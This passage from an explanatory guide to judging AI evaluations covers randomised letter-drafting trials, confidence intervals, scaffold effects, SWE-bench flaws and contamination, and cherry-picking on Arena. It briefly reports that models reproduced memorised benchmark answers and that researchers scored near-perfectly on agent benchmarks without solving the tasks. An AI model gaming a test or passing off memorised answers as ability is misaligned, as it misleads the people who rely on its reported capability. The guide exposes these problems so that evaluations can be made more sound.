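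The 19% slowdown applies to experts using early-2025 tools on large projects they had known for years. METR (2026) tried to update it with a second experiment, begun in August 2025, on ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR believes that AI now speeds programmers up, probably by more than these figures, but it calls the data unreliable because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some jobs in case they were assigned to do them without AI. One programmer completed none of the jobs assigned to be done without it. The experiment therefore missed many of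 the people and jobs that AI helps most.

Asking users is easier, but the answers are hard to interpret. In a separate survey in early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much they gained from AI. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates of the gain in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 result. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people also overestimate the benefits of AI on simple non-programming tasks, such as finding another word for "enjoy".

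To find out whether the tool saves time, the benefits office can list the next 100 letters, toss a coin for each to decide whether the caseworker may use the tool, and record how long each reply takes, including corrections. METR's second experiment suggests that the office should do this early, while staff are still willing to write half the letters without the tool.

### A trial with 60 letters

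The office also needs to know how good the drafts are. A designed trial might go like this:

1. Freeze the tool. The vendor installs the version named in the contract, finishes any adjustments and leaves it alone until the trial is over.
2. Draw the letters. A clerk numbers all of last year's letters and picks 60 with a random number generator. Using a whole year brings in seasonal business such as rent increases. Nobody may swap out a letter for being handwritten or confusing. The clerk blacks out the names and checks that the tool can't look up the replies the office sent at the time.
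3. Write an answer key. Before anyone sees a draft, an experienced caseworker lists what each reply must contain, such as the right amount, deadline and form. The key supplies the feedback that casual users lack.
4. Define "acceptable" and set the pass mark. The office might accept a draft that matches the key, answers every question in the letter and needs no more than two minutes of editing. It might require 55 acceptable drafts out of 60.
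5. Define a serious error. This could be a draft that tells residents they have lost money they are entitled to, gives a wrong deadline or reveals someone else's details. The scorers record these separately from ordinary failures.
6. Get two drafts of each reply. The tool writes one, with no second attempts. A caseworker writes the other in the time the job normally allows. The clerk puts all 120 in the same layout, removes the signatures and shuffles them.
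7. Score them blind. Two supervisors who wrote none of the drafts score each one separately, without knowing whether a person or the tool wrote it. A third settles disagreements.

Blind scoring matters because a supervisor who distrusts AI will look harder for faults in a draft she knows came from the tool, and one who has argued for buying it may overlook them. The office can check whether the blinding worked by asking each scorer to guess who wrote each draft. Someone who can't tell should guess about 60 of the 120 correctly, and many more than 70 correct guesses suggests the tool has a recognisable style.

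Setting the pass mark beforehand stops the office from deciding, after getting 52, that 52 was what it had wanted all along. The choice of 55 has consequences that the manager can work out in advance:

| Tool's true rate of acceptable drafts | Chance of getting 55 or more out of 60 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 85% | 10% |
| 90% | 44% |
| 95% | 92% |

Poor tools reliably fail at this pass mark, and a tool as good as the vendor says rarely does, but a 90% tool passes nearly half the time. If 90% isn't good enough, the office needs a higher pass mark or more letters. The two supervisors already need 40 hours in total, because each scores all 120 drafts at ten minutes a draft.

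### What 57 out of 60 means

Suppose the supervisors accept 57 of the tool's 60 drafts. That is 95%, exactly what the vendor claimed, but a different 60 letters could easily have given 54 or 59. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that would include the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such trials. One standard method, Wilson's, takes the observed share *p* and the number of letters *n*, sets *z* to 1.96, and puts the ends of the range at

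[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

If 57 out of 60 drafts are acceptable, the range is about 86% to 98%. At 1,000 letters a week, that means between 17 and 137 unacceptable drafts, compared with 50 if the vendor's figure of 95% is right. The trial makes it unlikely that the tool is terrible, but it doesn't confirm the vendor's figure. With 570 acceptable drafts out of 600, the range would narrow to between 93% and 96.5%, but the trial would take ten times the work.

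The staff drafts show whether 95% is better than what residents get now. Suppose the supervisors accept 54 of them, three fewer than they accepted from the tool. Only the letters where one draft passed and the other failed help to compare the two. Say the tool's draft alone passed on five letters and the caseworker's alone passed on two. If the tool and the staff were equally good, each of those seven letters would be like a coin toss, and seven tosses split 5–2 or more unevenly about 45% of the time. So the office has no good evidence that the tool beats its staff. But staff fall short of 100% too, so it would be unreasonable to reject the tool for three failures.

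### Errors too rare for 60 letters

Suppose that none of the tool's 60 drafts contained a serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* letters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably plausible, which is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 60 letters the rate is 3/60, or 5%, so the tool could still make 50 serious errors a week even though the trial found none.

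To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 letters contain a serious error, the office would need to check about 3,000 letters and find none. If it found one, it would need to check about 4,700 in total and find no others. Checking 3,000 drafts properly at ten minutes each takes 500 hours, which few offices will spend before buying anything.

A random sample can also miss an entire kind of letter. If 3% of letters concern a death in the family, a sample of 60 has a 16% chance of containing none. The office can add a batch of letters where a mistake would do the most harm. These are more likely to expose a serious error than the same number of random letters, but the office needs to score them separately from the 57 out of 60 because they don't represent the ordinary post.

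### What can change after the trial

During the trial, the vendor's engineers may spend weeks rewriting the tool's instructions until it handles this city's rules. That is legitimate if every customer gets the same service, but the trial then measures the tool and the engineers' work together. If the engineers tune the tool on the same 60 letters that the supervisors score, the result may not hold even for the next 60. The office can instead draw 120 letters at the start, give the vendor half to practise on and keep the other half hidden until scoring. It should also ask whether the contract covers the same help when the rules change.

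When the vendor replaces the model inside the tool, the office can run the sealed letters again and score the new drafts against the same key, as long as the vendor has never been able to keep copies. For this to work, the contract must require the vendor to announce these changes.

Staff change their habits as well. Once drafting is quick, caseworkers may send long replies where they used to phone. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), which analyses this kind of switching, points out that the time saved on tasks people take up because of AI can greatly exceed the gain in value. An office that counts letters sent could therefore record a large increase with little benefit to residents.

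Caseworkers may also check drafts less carefully over time. During a trial, everyone knows the drafts may contain mistakes. A year later, a caseworker who has approved several hundred good ones in a row may only skim the next. Supervisors can measure this by occasionally adding a draft with a known mistake and counting how many caseworkers catch it, while making sure that any missed drafts are stopped before they reach a resident.

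## Published evaluations: how a score is made and what it measures

A trial with 60 sealed letters and an answer key is a small evaluation. Researchers and AI companies publish much larger ones, usually based on benchmarks. The benefits office can read the results for free, but somebody else chose the tasks and conditions, and different choices can change a score considerably.

### One score from start to finish

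OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench v1.1. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this score for *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, a study of what a benchmark can still show once the best systems score near 100%.

The makers of a benchmark begin by choosing tasks. In each CORE-Bench task, an AI agent receives the code and data behind a published scientific paper. It must get the code running and answer a question about the output, such as which study group had the highest median on a heart measurement. The makers used only papers whose code they knew could run. Code from a randomly chosen paper may not run, so a random sample would probably have produced lower scores. The choice of subjects may also affect the score. The 39 tasks come from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. On another 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, the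 same agent scored 89.5%, but with so few tasks the difference could easily be due to chance.

Next, the tester chooses the set-up. A language model only produces text, so an agent also needs a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. On the same 39 tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex CLI, and 51.3% with another scaffold, CORE-Agent. On the heart question, for example, the model with CORE-Agent missed the right program, which was one folder deeper than it had searched, and took an answer from an unrelated document. With Codex CLI, the model found the program, corrected the file locations and ran it.

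CORE-Agent isn't simply a bad scaffold, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got every task right with it:

| Scaffold | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 51.3% | 100% |
| OpenCode | 84.6% | 82.1% |
| The developer's own (Codex CLI or Claude Code) | 94.9% | 92.3% |

The models' reasoning settings also varied a little between rows. Even so, one journalist could use this table to report that Claude is far ahead and another that GPT-5.4 is slightly ahead.

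Time limits and computing power can also affect a score. In one task, Opus 4.6 computed the correct answer, but the 45 minutes ran out before the scaffold collected it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a test of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent does through a computer's command line, with six settings for memory and processing power. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Some tasks crashed under the strict limit, while a generous one let the model use tools that needed more computing resources.

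The tester then runs the model, whose answers vary from one run to the next even when nothing else changes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a benchmark of programming problems. A score based on one run per problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they used. A tester who counts a problem as solved when any of several attempts works will get a higher score than one who allows a single attempt, because the model has more chances to succeed, as it does when a demonstration video is filmed with retakes.

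Grading can go wrong too. An agent on CORE-Bench can lose a mark over how a number is rounded. Nadgir and colleagues corrected 15 errors in an earlier version of the benchmark, including wrong answers in the key and impossible tasks. Many of these errors went unnoticed while agents were weak, because the agents failed before they reached the faulty part.

GPT-5.4 got 37 of 39 tasks right, so its average score is 94.9%. This average gives every task equal weight, although a user may care about some far more than others. It also doesn't show which tasks the system failed. An older model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 82.1% with each of two scaffolds, but on 12 of the 39 tasks it succeeded with one scaffold and failed with the other.

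Finally, someone reports the score. GPT-5.4 has scored both 94.9% and 51.3% on CORE-Bench. To interpret either score, readers need to know the benchmark version, the scaffold, the model's settings and the number of runs. They also need the number of tasks. With only 39 tasks, the 95% confidence interval around 94.9% runs from 83.1% to 98.6%.

### Why a one-point lead can mean nothing

Companies often announce a new model by showing that it scores a point or two more than a rival. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to check whether such a lead could be luck. He treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that the testers could have asked. Another draw would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much scores typically vary between draws. For a score *p* on *n* questions with right or wrong answers,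 it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Suppose that model A answers 348 of 400 questions correctly (87%) and model B answers 352 (88%). The calculation goes like this:

1. The standard error for A is √(0.87 × 0.13/400), or 1.68 points.
2. The standard error for B is √(0.88 × 0.12/400), or 1.62 points.
3. The standard error of the difference is √(1.68² + 1.62²), or 2.33 points.
4. The 95% interval for B's lead is 1 ± 1.96 × 2.33, which runs from −3.6 to +5.6 points.

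B could therefore be more than five points better than A, or more than three points worse.

If both models answered the same questions, the tester can compare them more precisely by going question by question, as the benefits office did with its two sets of drafts. Suppose B alone was right on 20 questions and A alone on 16. The standard error of the difference falls to about √36/400, or 1.5 points, and the interval narrows to between −1.9 and +3.9. That still includes zero, and two equally good models would split those 36 questions 20–16 or more unevenly about 62% of the time. At the same rate of disagreement, it would take around 3,500 questions to distinguish a one-point lead from chance.

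Running the test several times and averaging the scores reduces the noise from the model's changing answers, but not the noise from which questions the testers chose. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates both kinds of noise and reports that testers can detect differences several times smaller when they both average and compare results question by question.

Published error ranges, where they exist, are often too narrow. Many tests ask several questions about one passage, or the same question in ten languages, and a model that misreads the passage may get every question about it wrong. Miller found that allowing for such related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. Messing reported in 2026 that standard errors from typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language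 Models* (2026), so the correct ones would be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

Scores can differ because of the test set-up as well as sampling error. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points on agent benchmarks unless the testers have documented and matched the conditions.

### Whether the score supports the claim

A precise score can still be poor evidence for the claim it is used to support. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a test score. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) applies this idea from educational and psychological testing to AI. It stresses that no test is valid in general, because the same score may support one claim and not another.

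The three questions in the Stanford HAI guide cover the claim, the test and whether the two match. To answer the last one, the reader has to know whether the claim is about a criterion, which a tester can measure directly (such as accuracy on the exercises in an algebra textbook), or a construct, which a tester can measure only through indirect signs (such as mathematical reasoning). Suppose a model solves most problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. This is reasonable evidence that it can do the algebra exercises, which use some of the same techniques. It is much weaker evidence that the model reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, because that also takes common sense and the ability to adapt. A claim needs more supporting evidence the further it goes beyond what was tested.

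Salaudeen and colleagues list five kinds of validity. Each corresponds to a question that the benefits office could ask about a test of its letter tool:

| Kind of validity | Question | Possible problem with a test of the letter tool |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the tasks cover everything the claim covers? | The test contains no handwritten letters. |
| Criterion | Do the scores agree with, or predict, a result people already trust? | Tools with higher scores need just as many corrections from supervisors. |
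| Construct | Does the test measure the abstract quality in the claim and nothing else? | A test of "understanding residents" gives high marks for polite wording. |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | The test used another city's rules. |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the scores? | Caseworkers stop checking drafts because the score was high. |

The five kinds of validity seldom matter equally for a given claim. If the claim is about exactly what the test measured, content and external validity matter most. If it is about some other measurable result, the reader should look for proof that the scores predict that result, which is criterion validity. Claims about "reasoning" or "understanding" raise the hardest problem, construct validity, because nobody can measure these qualities directly and compare them with the scores.

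### GPQA and three claims

GPQA, the science test behind Anthropic's 87% for "graduate-level reasoning", has 448 questions, each with four possible answers. Experts wrote the questions to be hard to look up. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were studying for a PhD in the right field got 65% correct, or 74% after a correction for problems that the experts identified afterwards. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with unrestricted web access and more than half an hour per question.

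On a test with four options per question, random guessing would score 25% on average. If a model could reliably answer a share *k* of the questions and picked at random on the rest, its expected score would be *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score of 87% would mean that it could reliably answer about 83% of them. This is a simplification, because a model that can rule out two wrong options has a 50% chance of picking the right answer.

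The narrowest claim people draw from a high GPQA score is that the model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Salaudeen and colleagues think the score mostly supports this, since experts wrote the questions and the gap between experts' and outsiders' scores shows that specialist knowledge matters. Their two publications disagree on whether GPQA results generalise to other graduate-level tests. The Stanford HAI guide says they do, while *Measurement to Meaning* calls this unverified because nobody had compared GPQA with other multiple-choice science tests. The more cautious view seems right, because neither publication describes such a comparison.

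The broader claim that the model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised scientific fields may be true, but it would need support from tests that cover more fields and ask open-ended questions. GPQA has no questions on medicine or engineering, and it gives four answers to choose from, which a working scientist doesn't get.

The broadest claim is that the model has general reasoning ability. This may well be true of a model with a high GPQA score, but the researchers find the score alone insufficient evidence for it. They would want to see results on other kinds of reasoning, such as logic puzzles and philosophy, and evidence that GPQA scores correlate with marks in real graduate exams. The researchers describe their ratings as subjective, and another expert might rate the evidence differently.

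Many companies now report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. A company that compares its model's Diamond score with the experts' 65% is therefore comparing results on two different sets of questions, and Diamond leaves out the ones the experts found hardest.

A vendor may tell the benefits office that its tool runs on a model with a high GPQA score. That score measures how well the model answers chemistry questions. It would also be useful evidence of how well the tool drafts letters if earlier trials had shown that models with higher GPQA scores wrote more acceptable drafts.

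### What 445 benchmark papers reported

Gaps between tests and claims are common in research as well as in advertising. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology, published up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A language model then screened out papers that didn't introduce a suitable benchmark, which left 522 for people to check. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read 445 of these and answered the same questions about each.

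About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness", which researchers understand in different ways. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Many used invented ones, such as questions about what the characters in a fictional conversation believe. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest would have to do the calculation themselves to tell whether a lead was due to chance. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

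The way researchers collect questions can also distort the results. For example, a benchmark that reuses a school exam taken without calculators will contain numbers easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that a high score on such a benchmark wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling, which is how the benefits office chose its 60 letters.

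These percentages are less precise than their decimal places make them look. For the 46 papers that two reviewers read, agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The review also provides little evidence about tests that companies build for themselves and never submit to a conference.

### Flawed tests and leaked answers in SWE-bench Verified

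SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of programming ability. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real request to fix or change a piece of open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The model receives the request and the code as it stood before the change, and writes a solution. Tests the model can't see, taken from the human programmers' change, then check whether the solution works. OpenAI built this version in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier version and keeping the best.

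In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Staff wanted to know whether the models or the test was limiting progress. They selected the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each.

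The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In one problem, the request was to make a program show extra information in its diagrams, but the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the request. A programmer who solved the problem but gave the function another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the request. The rest of the flawed problems had various other flaws.

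The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the 500. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%, so the best models may have been closer to the highest score they could fairly get than their results suggested.

OpenAI also found contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that staff considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only" that the request didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from a later release of the software. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with questions about the benchmark. Given only a problem's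 ID, Gemini reproduced details of the request and the exact fix, and Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

These examples leave little doubt that all three models had seen some of the answers. They don't show how much this raised any model's score, and OpenAI gave no estimate. Other evidence is harder to interpret. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which models could name the relevant file for up to 76% of SWE-bench problems, compared with up to 53% for software outside the benchmark. But *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) notes that reviewers had chosen the SWE-bench Verified problems for their clear descriptions, which could make the right file easier to guess. It reports that many problems were open to contamination but fewer were confirmed to be contaminated.

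### The same trouble with SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited it too. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

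In October the data company Scale AI and the AI developer Reflection AI released a repaired version. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that 23 engineers spent 404 hours on it. The team repaired 391 of the original 731 tasks and removed 89, a total of 480 (66%). They counted a task as repaired if any of its own files had changed, and 15 of the changes were rewordings that fixed no defect, so the 66% doesn't show that two thirds of the old results were wrong.

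The repairs did matter for some tasks. One task was to write a program that lists the applications on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, the hidden test required "Sample", but the instructions led agents to answer "Sample.app". No system solved the original task. After the engineers added the missing rule to the instructions, all five systems in the comparison solved it.

On the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.1%, a difference of two tasks. Dan and colleagues say that such small gaps at the top are not differences in capability. Among lower scores, the scaffold could still change the result. A model called Inkling scored from 84.1% to 91.6% with three different scaffolds. The repairs made the grading fairer, but some of the solutions may still come from memory, because the software fixes were public before developers trained these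 models.

A score can mislead because tasks are faulty, answers have leaked, or it's possible to score well without solving the tasks. In 2026, researchers obtained near-perfect scores on several agent benchmarks in this last way.

### The case for benchmarks

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that people found these flaws because the tests were public. Anyone, including OpenAI's engineers, could read every request, test and solution in SWE-bench Verified. A vendor's private test of its letter tool might contain just as many mistakes, but nobody outside the company could find them. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, also points out that public benchmarks let others reproduce and verify a result. But publication also puts the answers where developers collect their training data, which makes public benchmarks easy to contaminate.

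*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes keeping public rankings but requiring each to come with an audit trail. The trail would include the results of any audits, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaned-up part of the benchmark. Some maintainers already correct their benchmarks as problems emerge. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set new limits on time and computing power for version 4.0.

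Defenders also argue that a flawed test can still put systems in roughly the right order. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Correcting them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed their order. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. An unfair task tends to lower everyone's score, so it weakens a rate claim more than a comparison claim. Contamination is more dangerous for comparisons, because one developer's model may have been trained on far more of the answers than another's.

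Chance and memorisation are unlikely to fully explain large increases in scores over time. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out. Later models scored much higher, and the difference can't be luck, because sampling error on 198 questions is about 3.5 points. Memorised answers could account for part of the rise, but models also improved on tests written after their training. Benchmark scores can also have some connection with practical usefulness. Nadgir and colleagues had five people reproduce results from 20 papers, sometimes with help from GPT-5.4 and sometimes without AI, and the work took about twice as long without AI. The sample was small and the participants were among the study's own researchers, but this kind of evidence can connect a score to practical work.

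Kearns adds that nobody has to rely on a single benchmark. Dozens of tests bear on whether a model can do mathematics, so the errors in individual tests should partly cancel out. This works only for errors that differ from test to test. If most mathematics benchmarks consist of short problems with one correct answer, averaging a hundred of them won't show whether a model can notice that the calculation for a resident's question used the wrong income figure.

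## Open, reproducible testing compared with results the vendor controls

Scores in sales brochures rarely come with public files like those for SWE-bench Verified. When the vendor tells the benefits office that 95% of drafts are acceptable, the office gets one number from a test the vendor designed, ran and marked.

### What a tester has to release

A test is reproducible if the tester reports it fully enough for an outsider to repeat it and compare the result, which means releasing eight things. The table compares a fully open test with a typical launch announcement, in which a company lists its new model's scores beside those of rivals.

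| Item | Typical launch table | Fully open test | Doubt it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | A product name | A dated version number, or the model file itself | Can customers get the model that earned the score? |
| Tasks | The benchmark's name | Every task, and a list of any left out | Did the tester drop the hard ones? |
| Instructions | Usually missing | The full text given to the model | Did hints or special wording help? |
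| Tools | A note such as "with tools" | The scaffold's code, with limits on time and computing power | Did other software do part of the work? |
| Number of attempts | Sometimes a footnote | The number of runs and how the tester combined them | Is this the best of several retakes? |
| Grader | Usually missing | The answer key and marking rules | Was the marking lenient? |
| Raw outputs | A few chosen examples | Every answer | Do the answers deserve their marks? |
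| Failed runs | Missing | A log of every run, including abandoned ones | Did the tester throw away bad results? |

Companies often give some of the missing details in footnotes or a longer technical document, and these can matter when a newspaper chart puts two companies' scores side by side without them. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, then used all 500 for Claude 4. It averaged five runs for Claude Opus 4.5 and 25 for Opus 4.6. OpenAI used a set of 477 problems. A model that solved 382 of those 477 would score 80.1%, but its score on all 500 could be as low as 76.4% if it failed the other 23, or as high as 81.0% if it solved them.

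In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI testers from nine countries and the European Union, published a guide to good practice called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It recommends that testers record the model version, the company running the model, the exact version of the test code and every setting. It also recommends that they keep full logs of what the model and any AI grader wrote, and list the settings they tried and discarded, with reasons. Finally, it recommends preregistration, which means writing down the plan and having someone review it before the test begins.

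The guide also tells testers to adjust their instructions on one set of questions and report the score on another. With 200 questions, a tester might explore with three, adjust on about 150 and report the score on the rest. The guide calls ignoring this rule "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in getting the best out of a model. The benefits office avoids this mistake by letting the vendor practise on half of its letters and hiding the other half.

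The guide mostly advises testers to keep these records, though, and has less about publishing them, so a buyer may have to request them. For someone without technical staff, the raw outputs are the most useful to request. A caseworker can read 60 of the vendor's test letters alongside the drafts the tool wrote and mark the drafts herself, without using the tool. Rerunning the test requires nearly everything else in the table, plus access to the model and money for computing.

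A rerun won't give exactly the same score. The International Network points out that a model's answers vary even when the tester sets randomness to zero, partly because of how a provider's computers group requests. The outsider therefore checks whether the two scores differ by more than chance would explain.

Openness doesn't make a test relevant, either. The vendor could release all eight items for a test on tidy typed enquiries, and the result would still be little evidence of how the system handles handwritten pages. But the office could see the problem before signing the contract.

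### Workado's 98 percent

Outsiders could easily have checked the accuracy that Workado advertised for its detector of AI-written text. The company told customers that it had drawn on many kinds of text, such as blogs and Wikipedia, so that the detector would suit ordinary users. CyberScoop reported that, according to the FTC's complaint, the model came from Hugging Face, a public website where developers share models, and was trained on ChatGPT's output but not that of other commercial models.

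The 53% accuracy that the FTC contrasted with the advertised 98% came from independent testing, and a gap that large takes little testing to find. If a customer gave the detector ten AI-written blog posts, a detector that is right 98% of the time would get seven or fewer correct about once in 1,200 tries. One that is right 53% of the time would score that low in about 92% of tries. Distinguishing 98% from 95% would take hundreds of texts.

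The FTC filed its complaint in April 2025, calling the 98% claim unsubstantiated and deceptive. After a public comment period, the commissioners voted 3–0 to finalize the settlement, and the law firm FKKS dates the final order to August 28, 2025. Workado may not make claims about how well its detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and send the FTC a compliance report after one year and then annually for three more years. Each violation of such an order can cost up to $53,088.

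The phrase "at the time" rules out advertising a number first and looking for a test to support it later. But the order doesn't require Workado to publish its evidence, so a customer who wants to know which texts the company tested still has to ask. The order also binds only Workado, so other vendors have to infer from it what the agency would expect of them.

### Choosing the best of 27 versions

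A company can report an accurate score and still mislead readers by staying silent about the others. The best-documented case concerns Arena, a website that ranks AI models by public vote. It began in 2023 as a university project called Chatbot Arena and was later known as LMArena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores, using a formula in which the chance that model A beats model B is

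1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)),

where *A* and *B* are the two models' scores. A model with a 100-point lead should therefore win 64% of the votes, and one with a 10-point lead 51%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that companies could enter several versions of an unreleased model under false names, see the scores privately and publish only the best. To identify these companies, the researchers collected 5,864 match-ups between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models which company had made them. They found that Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released its Llama 4 models and that Google had ten, but they found none from universities.

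Picking the best of several scores creates the same problem as picking the best of several video takes. If a company tests *N* versions whose measured scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of *σ*, picking the highest raises the expected score by roughly *σ*√(2 ln *N*) points compared with a single entry.

The size of the gain depends mostly on *σ*. The paper's summary of the simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, while the detailed description gives about 50 points from 20 versions. In an appendix, the estimated gain from 50 identical copies is about 18 points, because luck alone produces a spread of about 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. That estimate uses an approximate formula that overestimates the gain, and a more exact calculation gives 14. If the versions also differ in quality, with a spread of 20 points, the appendix's estimate for 50 versions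 rises to about 56 points. By the same formula, gaining 100 points from ten versions would take a spread of nearly 50 points, so the 100-point figure looks more like an extreme case than a typical one.

The researchers also ran a test on the real site. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which made these models and competes on the leaderboard.

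LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It called the spread behind the 100-point figure arbitrary and noted that the error ranges for the two identical copies overlapped. LMArena also said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguished picking a lucky score from picking a better model, and argued that helping companies pick better models is part of a benchmark's job.

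The operator has the better case on luck. Its figure of 11 points is close to the researchers' 18, and even an 18-point lead means winning fewer than 53% of votes. Real differences between versions are harder to dismiss. A company that tests 27 versions learns which one Arena's voters like best, which may not be the one that gets the most facts right. A rival that enters only one model doesn't get that choice, so the comparison is uneven even if each score is accurate.

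Companies can also train their models on the data they receive from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download) had received under a third between them. When the researchers trained a small model on a mixture with 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test drawn from the site's questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result might not carry over to human voters.

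Arena has since changed its rules. Under a May 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025), if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena marked the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in after release. Arena also promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025. By April 2026, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), it marked every model that had collected votes before release as preliminary until the model had enough new ones. The 2026 rules mention releasing only "a fraction" of the site's data and don't repeat the promise about votes. Since July 2025, Arena has also kept a public log of changes to its scoring method.

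These changes deal with lucky scores but not hidden ones, because the results for unreleased versions still go only to the company that made them. A reader who sees one Arena score therefore can't tell whether the company tested one version or 27. Singh and colleagues had asked for a rule that every score be made public and stay public.

### Who reports what

First-party testing is done by the developer or vendor, and third-party testing is done by someone independent of it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares first-party and third-party reporting on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. It draws on interviews with developers, 186 reports that developers published when releasing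 models, and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely third-party.

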